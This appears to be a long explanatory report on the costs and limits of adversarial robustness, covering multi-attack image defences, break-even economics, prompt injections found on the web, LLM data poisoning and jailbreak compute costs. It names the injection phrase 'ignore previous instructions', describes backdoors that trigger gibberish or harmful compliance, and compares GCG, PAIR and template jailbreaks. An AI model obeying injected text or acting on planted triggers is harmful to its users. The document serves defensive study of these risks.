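With $\alpha = 1$, an attacked image with a margin of 0.85 gets a weight of 0.43, and a misclassified one with a margin of $-0.3$ gets 1.35. Training therefore concentrates on the vulnerable images. A conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network had 53.38% robust accuracy when the attacker treated all images alike but only 19.78% when the attacker favoured vulnerable ones. Weighting the images raised the second figure to 23.62% without lowering the first. The weighting improves protection against one threat but doesn't help a developer choose between threats.

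### Attacks nobody foresaw

All these methods need a list of attacks in advance. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues tested what happens when the list is incomplete. They attacked 16 robust CIFAR-10 models in nine ways, each at 20 strengths, making 180 attacks. Besides attacks under the three limits on pixel values, these included colour shifts, small movements of pixels, elastic distortions and changes to compressed images. No model had trained on all of them.

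Some of the attacks are much harder to resist than others, so they scored each model against a specialist:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{model's accuracy under the attack}}{\text{accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack}}$$

Each score is a model's accuracy against an attack as a percentage of the specialist's, so a model with 30% accuracy where the specialist has 60% scores 50. The highest average score across the attacks was 67.76, but the highest score for a model's worst attack was only 3.30. The specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so even that model was right at most 3.3% of the time under its worst attack, whereas random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time.

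The model with the best average score was trained on all three limits on pixel values, with extra images. The runner-up scored 65.44 after training on only one limit, with a million synthetic images. A version of the best model trained without extra data scored lower, at 63.54. The training methods differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that adding data can help as much against unfamiliar attacks as training on more types of attack.

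Several findings from single attacks did not hold for several attacks at once. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues trained networks against changes limited by a measure of how different two images look to people. Smaller networks generally scored higher than larger ones, perhaps because the larger ones fitted the training attack too closely. Two other changes raised the average score without a similar gain in the worst one. Longer training lowered the worst score, because accuracy against elastic distortions fell. Extra images raised the average to 69.14 but made little difference to the worst score.

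If no model can resist every future attack, a developer can still prepare to repair a model quickly. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, propose judging a defence over time. The defence should stay accurate on unaltered images and known attacks, but it may make more errors when a new attack appears. Within a fixed period, an update must reduce the error on the new attack to the level the developer accepts for known ones. For example, a company might tolerate 60% error on a new attack for a week, but only 40% after that.

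In the hardest version of this problem, the developer sees only the attacked inputs, without correct labels or the original images. Learning from those inputs also gives attackers a way to poison the model. Dai, Xiang and colleagues therefore suggest starting with an easier version, which they call continual adaptive robustness. In this version, the developer learns how the new attack works, perhaps from a published paper or an internal security team, and can generate examples of it from the original training data.

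Retraining from scratch on all known attacks whenever a new type appears is slow and wasteful. If three types become known one after another, retraining with the "max" strategy takes $23 + 43 + 63 = 129$ units per image, about twice the 63 needed if the developer had known all three at the start. Adjusting the existing model should take less compute, but the model may lose its resistance to earlier attacks. Dai, Xiang and colleagues warn that a fair test must record how long each update takes and vary the order in which attacks appear, since some orders may be easier to learn than others. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) presents what it describes as the first defence designed for attacks that become known over time. It gives the example of a company whose deployed model resists limited pixel changes when researchers publish an attack that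 moves pixels around.

Results from 2026 show that even familiar attacks are still hard to defend against in combination. *S2O* adds a term based on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing method, and claims the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 for two sets of limits. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a model that sends each image to different specialist parts of the network. On CIFAR-100, the model reached 18.23% union accuracy against the three pixel limits, compared with 15.21% for multi steepest descent. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 39.65% and 35.84%.

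Standard tests can miss these weaknesses. *Auto-ART* (2026) compared the accuracy of ten RobustBench models under the usual limit on changes to each colour value with their accuracy under several limits. Average accuracy across the limits was 12.3 percentage points lower, and worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower. For models trained on the usual limit, attacks that instead limit the sum of the changes were consistently the most damaging. Tramèr and Boneh had measured the same gap in 2019.

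## A company deciding whether a robust model is worth building

A company deciding whether to build a robust model needs the same evidence about real attackers as a developer weighting attacks by likelihood. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies have no immediate need for a robust model, because attacks are unlikely or because ordinary security measures can deal with them more cheaply. It cites a survey of 28 companies in 11 industries, in which only six of the companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

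### The break-even condition

Their argument rests on a simple comparison of expected costs, which uses these quantities:

- $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.
- $z$ is the accuracy lost by making the model robust, so the robust model's accuracy is $A-z$.
- $p$ is the share of all inputs that are attacks.
- $c_n$ is the cost of an ordinary error, and $c_a$ the cost of an error that an attacker causes.
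- $D_R$ is the extra cost of building the robust model.

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on unaltered ones. The expected cost of errors per input is then

$$\text{ordinary model:}\quad c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p$$

$$\text{robust model:}\quad c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is worth having if it saves more on attacks than it loses through extra ordinary errors:

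$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) > c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

If $r = c_a/c_n$ is the number of times an attacker's error costs as much as an ordinary one, this becomes a limit on how much accuracy the company can afford to lose:

$$z < \frac{r\,p\,A}{1-p+r\,p}$$

When both kinds of error cost the same, $r$ is 1 and the condition is $z < pA$. Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. The condition then holds if the robust model loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Out of 10,000 inputs, the ordinary model gets all 100 attacked ones wrong and 495 of the other 9,900, or 595 errors. A robust model with 94.05% accuracy also makes 595 errors.

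Raff and colleagues reach the same result for equal costs, but one of their general equations leaves out a $z$ and another has a minus sign that should be a plus. The formula implies that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is most accurate, because the permitted loss $pA$ grows with $A$, but they write the opposite.

The table gives the largest loss of accuracy, in percentage points, that a company can accept when the ordinary model is 95% accurate.

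| Share of inputs attacked | Equal costs | Attacker's error costs 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.94 |

When the permitted loss of clean accuracy is small, having ten times as many attacks has nearly the same effect as each attack being ten times as costly. Robust CIFAR-10 models lose about 8 points of clean accuracy on average, partly because training data is limited. A loss that large would be acceptable in only three of the nine cases.

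Equal costs are unrealistic for many businesses, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If a bank's model wrongly approves a loan to an ordinary customer, the customer may still repay it, and the bank can go to court if they don't. A fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. Lending to the fraudster could therefore cost orders of magnitude more, which can make a robust model worthwhile even when attacks are rare.

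### Adding the cost of training

The company must also recover the extra cost of building the robust model. With equal error costs $c$ and $N$ predictions over the model's lifetime, the condition is

$$N\,c\,(pA-z) > D_R$$

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate ($A$), 1% of inputs are attacked ($p$), the robust model loses half a percentage point of accuracy ($z$), and each error costs 10 dollars. The robust model then avoids an average of 0.0045 errors per prediction, which saves 4.5 cents. If the ordinary model costs 50,000 dollars to train and the robust model costs nine times as much, the company recovers the extra 400,000 dollars after about 9 million predictions. If the robust model costs 100 times as much, that takes about 110 million predictions. If $z$ is larger than $pA$, the saving is negative and the company never recovers the extra cost.

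Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. That is high for adversarial training alone. They cite Mądry and colleagues for the figure, but the attacks used in that work multiply the computation per training step by roughly 6 to 28, so the rest would have to come from larger networks, more data or repeated runs. The company also pays for the extra computation each time it retrains, so if it replaces the model every quarter, it has only three months to recover that cost.

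The choice of hardware also affects the extra cost of a robust model. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (*A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, 2024) propose a statistical method for predicting how long a model will withstand attacks under different training settings. In their tests, newer and more powerful processors shortened training, but the extra money and electricity they used far outweighed the gain in accuracy.

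### Robust models that still fail

No current image classifier resists attacks as well as the calculation assumes. Let $R$ be the share of attacked inputs that the robust model gets right, and $S$ the share that the ordinary model gets right. The robust model is then worth having, again leaving aside training costs, if

$$p > \frac{z}{z+r\,(R-S)}$$

The figures below are from a constructed calculation, not from Raff and colleagues. They use the 73.7% robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network and assume that robustness lowers clean accuracy by 6.3 points. The first row assumes that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on clean ones, at 93.7%.

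| Attacked inputs classified correctly | Break-even share of attacks, equal costs | Break-even share, cost ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust model 93.7%, ordinary model 0% | 6.3% | 0.07% |
| Robust model 73.7%, ordinary model 0% | 7.9% | 0.09% |
| Robust model 93.7%, ordinary model 67% | 19% | 0.24% |

Allowing for the robust model's failures raises the break-even point by only about a quarter. The cost of an error caused by an attack, relative to an ordinary error, matters far more. If both cost the same, about one input in 13 would have to be an attack for the company to break even, but if the error caused by an attack costs 100 times as much, fewer than one in 1,000 would be enough.

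The last row allows for weaker attackers. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a system succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. If an ordinary model already withstands two thirds of attacks, a robust model can stop fewer additional ones, so attacks have to be at least three times as common to justify building it.

The company should therefore count only the attacks that the robust model would stop and the ordinary one wouldn't. Spammers may attack a filter all day, but if they use tricks that adversarial training doesn't cover, $R-S$ is zero and the robust model isn't worth building at any attack rate.

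### Rating nine kinds of attack

Raff and colleagues combine three types of attack with three levels of attacker knowledge to judge which attacks are likely enough to matter. Their white-box attacker is stronger than usual, with full knowledge of the model and its defences and a copy of the training data.

| Type of attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
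| Inversion and model theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic, low likelihood | Realistic, medium likelihood | Impractical |

A realistic attack has a reasonable chance of success, and a robust model would be an important defence against it. An unrealistic attack is unlikely unless the company has been negligent. Solvable attacks happen, but other tools can stop them. Impractical attacks require so much information that the attacker would do better to try something else. Raff and colleagues put the likelihood of both unrealistic and impractical attacks at close to zero.

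They rate white-box attacks as impractical mainly because someone with that much access has easier options. An intruder in a hospital's computers could subtly alter a scan so that a model misses a cancer, but changing the patient's record would take less work. Malware authors can use off-the-shelf "packing" software, which disguises a program's code, instead of computing an adversarial example.

Raff and colleagues recommend differential privacy against inversion attacks. It adds carefully measured randomness so that a model's answers reveal little about any one person's data. The US Census Bureau, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft have used it. Raff and colleagues doubt that stealing a model is usually worth the effort, since the thief's copy is at best as good as the original.

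A robust model is therefore the grid's preferred option for only two of the nine combinations, black-box and grey-box evasion. Even for those two, Raff and colleagues would first look for a cheaper alternative.

### Cheaper measures

One suggested defence against poisoning is to sign the training data. When someone labels an example, the company creates a cryptographic signature of the example and its label. If an attacker later changes either one, the signature no longer matches, and the company can return to an earlier, unaltered version of the data. An attacker could still get a job as a labeller and enter wrong labels, but this becomes harder if several people label each example.

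Evasion is harder when fewer people can query the model, so a company can ask for a credit card or a security key before giving access. It can also add fixed rules that an attacker must get past in addition to the model, and retrain the model regularly so that an attack developed against the old version may no longer work.

The company can estimate $p$ with a random audit, in which people carefully check a random sample of predictions. If it checks 3,500 random inputs and finds no attacks, it can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.09% of the total, which is the break-even point in the constructed example with a cost ratio of 100. The audit covers only the period from which the sample comes, and the checkers have to be able to recognise an attack.

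All of these measures have drawbacks. Sign-up requirements put off customers, and auditors need paying. But they don't make the model less accurate, and several protect against more than one kind of attack.

### An antivirus program and a tax office

Raff and colleagues apply their approach to eight publicly documented cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In one case, involving the antivirus program Cylance, they conclude that robust training was one of the few workable defences. Cylance used a machine-learning detector together with a list of harmless files, meant to prevent false alarms. Outsiders could take the program apart to find out which pieces of text the list relied on. When they added that text to malware, the detector classified it as safe.

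Cylance couldn't have prevented the attack by limiting access, because it sold the program to home users, and anyone could buy a copy and study it. Raff and colleagues report that Cylance's response included robust methods. The attack was an old idea, since spammers had long added "good words" to their messages to get past filters.

In the other case, a government tax office in China used facial recognition to approve invoices. Criminals obtained photographs of other people and animated them with deepfake software, so the faces appeared to respond to the system. They stole $77 million. Raff and colleagues say a robust face classifier would have been the wrong remedy. The office could have used fingerprints or, better, had people register in person and given them cryptographic keys for signing invoices. Adversarial training against small pixel changes would probably have done little, because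 a deepfake shows a convincing picture of the right person.

Across the eight cases, robust training looked most useful when attackers could get hold of the model, through an earlier data theft or because the company had shipped it to customers. Raff and colleagues also recommend it for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They advise others to keep it in their long-term plans. As a company's other defences improve, attacking the model may become the easiest way in, so $p$ can change as they improve.

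### How reliable the ratings are

Raff and colleagues say that they inferred the likelihoods in the grid from each scenario and their own judgement, and that the ratings describe an average company. They classify the Cylance case as white-box evasion, which they rate as impractical, yet it is the case in which they most clearly recommend robust training. A company that puts its model on customers' computers should therefore ignore the rating for white-box evasion.

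Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, weaken that rating further. Raff and colleagues already noted that many image systems start from the same public networks, which makes some details easy to guess. The same is true of a chatbot built on an open language model. An attacker may not know how the company adapted the model, but can develop attacks on the public version and then try them on the company's product. Their analysis first appeared as a preprint in 2023, when fewer companies built products this way.

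A 2025 study challenges the rating for poisoning more directly. Raff and colleagues argue, in part, that an attacker who has to change a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. But Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that very little data can be enough to poison a model. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

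Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. This backdoor was meant to make the model write nonsense whenever it saw the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size, even though the largest model had over 20 times as much clean training data as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

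Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they planted a different backdoor during fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that follows pretraining. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

The results show that poisoning a language model takes less data than researchers had assumed, but not how often anyone tries it. Writing nonsense is also fairly harmless, and further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Still, the near-zero rating depends partly on attackers needing a lot of data, and 250 web pages may be enough. Signatures offer little protection because they show only that a document hasn't changed since the developer collected it, so a web page that was already poisoned will have a valid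 signature.

This means a company should ask where its model's training data came from, particularly if it bought or downloaded the model. But this doesn't strengthen the case for adversarial training, which mostly addresses other attacks.

### What attackers have done

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of what real attackers do. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or by an attacker who used gradients. They then examined a security company's phishing detector and found the 100 simply altered web pages described earlier.

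The detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in its training data, so its difficulties came mainly from unfamiliar pages rather than from changes carefully computed to fool it.

A 2021 competition also suggested that knowledge of the subject can replace computation. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their own expertise. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winning team was the last, so the number of queries doesn't capture how much work an attack takes.

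Real systems also have defences around the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how spam at Facebook has to pass through several layers of detection. The first layers block attacks that depend on many attempts, and relatively few events reach the deep-learning models at the end. The system doesn't respond immediately, which makes it harder for a spammer to learn from each attempt. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues similarly say in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, although companies use it as part of a larger system.

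More recent work supports the general picture but adds little independent evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a gradient attack on a real network-intrusion detector, and says that most defences in that field require a lot for little return. The first claim comes from earlier work by Apruzzese, and the second supports the paper's own proposal. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who avoids gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best, so a lack of gradient attacks doesn't mean a model is safe from automated ones.

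A company can't work out how likely attacks are from lists of incidents. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) counted 26 documented attacks in MITRE ATLAS between 2016 and 2024. A keyword search of the AI Incident Database returned 254 results, but words such as "attack" also appear in unrelated reports. Neither source shows how many inputs the affected systems handled, which the company would need to calculate $p$. Victims may also keep quiet about attacks or fail to notice them. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves say they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

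### Prompt injection on the public web

Prompt injection is easier to count, because attackers often leave the text where anyone can find it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". After removing articles and tutorials about prompt injection, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The true number is higher, since the search would miss injections with unusual wording.

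Most of the injections were not attempts to steal anything. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two other search services, which brought the total to 15,387, and sorted the injections by purpose, allowing more than one purpose for each.

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
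| Revealing whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Many of the people who wrote the injections were website owners who wanted to keep AI systems away from their content. The injections also tended to stay in place. About 66% of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained one then.

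To see whether the injections worked, the researchers asked 13 language models to summarise pages that contained them. Small models followed the hidden instruction in 4.2% of trials, large open models in 1.2% and closed commercial models in 0.6%. Small models followed it most often, in 8% of trials, when they received only the page's plain text, which leaves out clues such as invisible formatting. Some of the rates for pages with their full code are misleadingly low because the page was too long for the model to produce a usable answer. The test involved only summaries, so it doesn't show what an agent with access to email or payments would do.

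Google also searched the same public archive and found a similar mixture of pranks, advertising and attempts to deter AI systems. It found few attempts to steal data, all unsophisticated, but the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several websites, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

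These figures can be used in the break-even formula for an assistant that reads web pages. As another constructed example, suppose that 8 pages in a million contain an injection and that the assistant already resists 99% of them. Further training stops the rest but spoils one ordinary answer in 1,000. The training is then worthwhile only if a successful injection costs at least 12,500 times as much as a spoiled answer, or 125 dollars if a spoiled answer costs one cent. An injection is unlikely to do that much damage if the assistant only writes summaries, but it easily could if the assistant can make payments.

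The crawl probably understates the danger to such an assistant. It covers public pages and leaves out email, private documents and most social media, where attackers can target a particular person or company. The injections on public pages were also mostly crude. When Google DeepMind's researchers attacked Gemini 2.5 through email, their best method still succeeded 53.6% of the time after adversarial training. A company therefore needs a separate estimate for each way text reaches its agent, because a low rate on the open web is weak evidence of a low rate in its inbox.

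The company should also treat the defence as a recurring cost. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that a company can't solve prompt injection once and then leave it behind. In the break-even formula, $D_R$ then becomes an annual cost, which the company has to recover from the attacks that the training stops that year.

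## Attackers who respond: the cost of jailbreaks and the choice of target

Past attack rates reflect past defences, so a company that uses them to weight attacks by likelihood is assuming that attackers won't change what they do when its defences change. But if it trains its model against the most common attack, attackers have a reason to switch to one that still works. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of fraudsters who learn that one huge transaction is likely to get them caught, and make many smaller ones instead. A bank that had set its defences by counting huge fraudulent transactions would then be guarding against a method the fraudsters had stopped using.

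### Two attacks and four units of defence

Suppose a developer faces two attacks, A and B, that do equal damage. In the past, 90% of attackers used A and 10% used B. Each unit of defence against an attack divides that attack's success rate by $e$ (about 2.72). An undefended attack always works, so one unit lowers its success rate to 37% and two units lower it to 14%. The developer has four units to divide between the two attacks.

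An extra unit always removes the same fraction of an attack's remaining expected loss, so it saves most where that loss is largest. The developer should therefore keep spending on whichever attack has the larger remaining loss until the two are equal. If $p$ is an attack's likelihood, $D$ its damage and $T$ the total budget, attack A should get

$$x_A = \frac{T}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p_A D_A}{p_B D_B}$$

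units, and B the rest. (If the formula gives A less than nothing or more than the whole budget, one attack gets everything.)

In this example, A gets $2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9 \approx 3.1$ units and B gets 0.9. If we count the damage of one successful attack as 1, the expected loss per attempt is 0.08, but it rises to 0.41 if every attacker switches to B. An equal split gives an expected loss of 0.14 whatever the attackers do. Weighting by past likelihood is better only if B makes up less than a quarter of attacks.

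An equal split can also deter people from attacking. Suppose success is worth five times the resources an attempt takes, so an attack is worthwhile only if it works more than 20% of the time. Neither attack is worthwhile when each faces two units of defence, but B becomes worthwhile when the split is 3.1 units against A and 0.9 against B.

In practice, training against one attack often gives some protection against another, so attackers switching does less harm than it does here. Returns can also diminish, as they did in Howe and colleagues' tests.

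### Security games

Game theorists study this problem with security games, in which a defender commits to a way of dividing limited resources among targets. The attacker observes the division and then chooses a target. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to plan patrols. In the air marshals' case, the flights are the targets and the marshals are the resources (*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, 2014).

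The defender usually has too few guards to cover everything, so they divide their time at random. If $c_i$ is the probability that target $i$ has a guard, the defender's expected payoff from an attack there, as given in *AI for Social Impact* (2020), is

$$c_i\,U^{c}(i) + (1-c_i)\,U^{u}(i)$$

where $U^c$ is the payoff if the target has a guard and $U^u$ the payoff if it doesn't. The attacker's payoff has the same form, with different values.

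Suppose an airport has one guard and two terminals. A successful attack would cost 3 million dollars at the large terminal and 1 million at the small one, and the guard prevents all damage at the terminal where he is stationed. If the guard always stands at the large terminal, the attacker goes to the small one and the loss is 1 million. If the guard spends half the time at each, the attacker chooses the large one, and the expected loss is 1.5 million. If the guard spends three quarters of the time at the large terminal, the expected loss is 750,000 dollars at either terminal, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one.

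The attacker will choose after seeing the defence, so a developer can apply the same idea to the two attacks by leaving the probabilities out of the allocation formula. When the damages are equal, this gives an equal split, which minimises the worst-case loss. If B does ten times as much damage as A, it gives 0.85 units to A and 3.15 to B, and the expected loss is 0.43 whichever attack is used. An equal split would allow a loss of up to 1.35.

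*Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) reports a similar result for a randomly generated security game, in which the best allocation cut the defender's expected loss by about 80% compared with covering every target equally. This is a single example, and the calculation assumes that an attacker with several equally good targets picks the one that hurts the defender least.

Kim and colleagues propose using security games to decide where to send the people and models that check AI systems. For example, a coding assistant might make more mistakes than a medical one, while the medical assistant's mistakes do more harm. Random checks would also make it harder for a dishonest data labeller to predict which answers someone will review. The proposal is untested, and Kim and colleagues say it is hard to estimate the payoffs and to learn how attackers behave from limited records of jailbreaks.

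Adversarial training also differs from patrols. A guard can be at one terminal today and the other tomorrow, but a trained model has the same weaknesses for every user until the developer updates it. An attacker who finds a weakness can keep using it until then.

### Adversarial risk analysis

A security game usually assumes that the attacker sees the defence, knows what each target is worth and always makes the best choice. Many games also assume that each side knows the other's aims, which is unlikely when the attacker is a criminal. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender instead estimates a probability for each choice the attacker might make. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) explains that the defender finds these probabilities by considering the problem from the attacker's side, while treating the attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain.

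In the two-attack example, suppose the developer thinks there is a one-in-six chance that every attacker will switch to B. B's expected share of attacks is then $\tfrac{5}{6}\times 10\% + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 100\% = 25\%$. With shares of 75% for A and 25% for B, the formula gives 2.55 units to A and 1.45 to B.

| Plan | Units for A and B | Loss if 90% still use A | Loss if everyone uses B | Average loss |
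|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past likelihoods | 3.10 and 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Allowing for a switch | 2.55 and 1.45 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Equal split | 2 and 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The middle plan avoids much of the loss if attackers move and gives up little if they don't. It still depends on the one-in-six estimate, which the developer may have little evidence for.

Naveiro and colleagues applied adversarial risk analysis to a spam filter. Their data consisted of 4,601 emails, and the filter looked only at whether each of 54 words appeared. A spammer could add one word to make a message look innocent. The method works as follows:

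1. The computer simulates many spammers. They differ in how much they gain when a message gets through, what it costs them to add a word, and how likely they think the filter is to catch each version.
2. It finds the best change for each simulated spammer. If 700 out of 1,000 would add a particular word, that change gets a probability of 0.7.
3. When a message arrives, the computer works out which original spam messages could have produced it and weights each by the probability of the change. It then compares the result with the chance that the message is innocent.

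The filter was more than 90% accurate on the attacked emails, while an ordinary filter missed much of the altered spam. It also did better on attacked emails than the ordinary filter did on unaltered ones. The simulated spammers almost always added a word, so a suspicious message without an added word was probably legitimate, which helped the filter raise fewer false alarms. That advantage could disappear if many real spammers don't alter their messages.

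In this test, the attacker behaved much as the filter's designers had assumed. Naveiro and colleagues then changed the attacker's beliefs about the filter, and accuracy stayed above 87%. They also compared their method, adversarial risk analysis, with a game-theory version that treated those beliefs as known exactly. The two did about equally well when that assumption was nearly right, and adversarial risk analysis did better when it was badly wrong. But the filter lost some accuracy when it allowed for much more uncertainty than there was.

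The method also takes a lot of computation because it has to consider possible changes for each incoming message. If spammers could add or remove any of the 54 words, there would be $2^{54}$ possible combinations. Naveiro and colleagues reduce the computation by limiting how many added words they consider and sampling from the possibilities.

### Measuring a jailbreak in FLOPs

Both approaches require some estimate of the resources an attacker must spend. Tests of chat models usually measure only how often a jailbreak works within a fixed number of attempts. If a jailbreak works on one model at the first attempt and on another at the tenth, both models have an attack success rate of 100% after ten attempts. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure the attacker's compute instead.

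They tested ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using harmful requests from HarmBench and a similar benchmark, JailbreakBench. They compared GCG and PAIR with a template attack, which puts the request into one of several ready-made prompts that disguise it. Each attack had up to ten steps, and a separate model with 8 billion parameters judged every answer.

A forward pass takes about $2NL$ FLOPs, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $L$ is the number of tokens. Each step of the template attack requires one answer from the target model and one judgement of that answer. PAIR adds the compute for its rewriting model, and GCG adds far more for its search over 128 candidate strings.

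Ehghaghi and colleagues plot a "risk-compute curve", which compares the average compute used per request with the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded, at each limit on the number of steps. A steep curve means the attack needs little compute to succeed. Where the curve levels off, more compute no longer helps the attacker. The table shows how much compute, in trillions of FLOPs, each attack used to succeed on half of the HarmBench requests.

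| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B, early version | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the compute needed rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Part of this difference arises because the totals include the judge, which takes about the same compute whatever model is under attack. An answer from the smallest model takes only about 0.3 trillion FLOPs, so most of the 8.2 trillion must come from the judge. Counting only the target's compute would show a much larger rise for templates. The success rates are better evidence that size gives little protection against templates. After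 ten steps, GCG's success rate was 99% on the smallest model and 73% on the largest, while the rate for templates fell only from 99% to 94%.

An attacker who wants to use as little compute as possible will choose the template attack, which needs the least in every row of the table. Extra safety training made Qwen3 4B harder to break with PAIR and easier to break with GCG, whose success rate after ten steps rose from 36% to 67%. Neither change matters much to an attacker who can use templates, which needed only 16% more compute after the training.

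Further training can also undo some of the protection. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The early version in the table was trained on example answers. Two later stages, which used preferences between answers and tasks with checkable results, halved the compute the template attack needed.

The compute figures are less precise than they look. Ten steps is very few for GCG, which Jain and colleagues ran for 500, so "not reached" doesn't mean a model is safe from it. The judge also makes mistakes. In one worked example, PAIR turned a request about downloading pirated files into one about sharing open-source software, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success. Errors like this make the compute needed to break a model look lower than it is.

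### Reusing attacks from a smaller model

GCG needs a model's parameters, which an attacker usually can't get for a commercial chat model. They can instead develop a string on an open model and try it on the commercial one. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this by developing strings on Qwen2.5 0.5B and using them on Qwen3 8B, which stood in for the closed model. (Their description of the setup names a different source model, but the results name this one.)

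The strings worked on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Running a model with a sixteenth as many parameters takes about a sixteenth as much compute. The success rate rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so the attacker couldn't raise it much further by running GCG for longer on the small model. A defender who estimates the compute GCG needs from the size of their own model will overestimate how much an attacker needs for a low rate of success.

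### Differences between kinds of harm

The compute an attack needs also depends on what the attacker wants. For Qwen3 4B with extra safety training, the template attack needed about five times as much compute to succeed on half of the harassment requests as on half of the cybercrime requests. On JailbreakBench, which has different categories, the largest difference between categories was about threefold.

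Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the training data, since sets of safety examples often cover some kinds of harm more than three times as well as others. They also report that the extra safety training made some categories easier to exploit for a given amount of compute. The text and a figure caption both name cybercrime and illegal activities among these categories, but the text adds chemical and biological weapons, while the caption adds misinformation instead.

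Attackers are less likely to switch to an easier kind of harm than to an easier method. Someone who wants to break into a computer can easily try another prompt, but probably won't ask for a harassing message instead just because the model is more likely to write one. So a developer has more reason to trust past likelihoods of attack when dividing effort among kinds of harm than among ways of asking for the same thing. This applies less to attackers who want to cause damage and don't much mind what kind.

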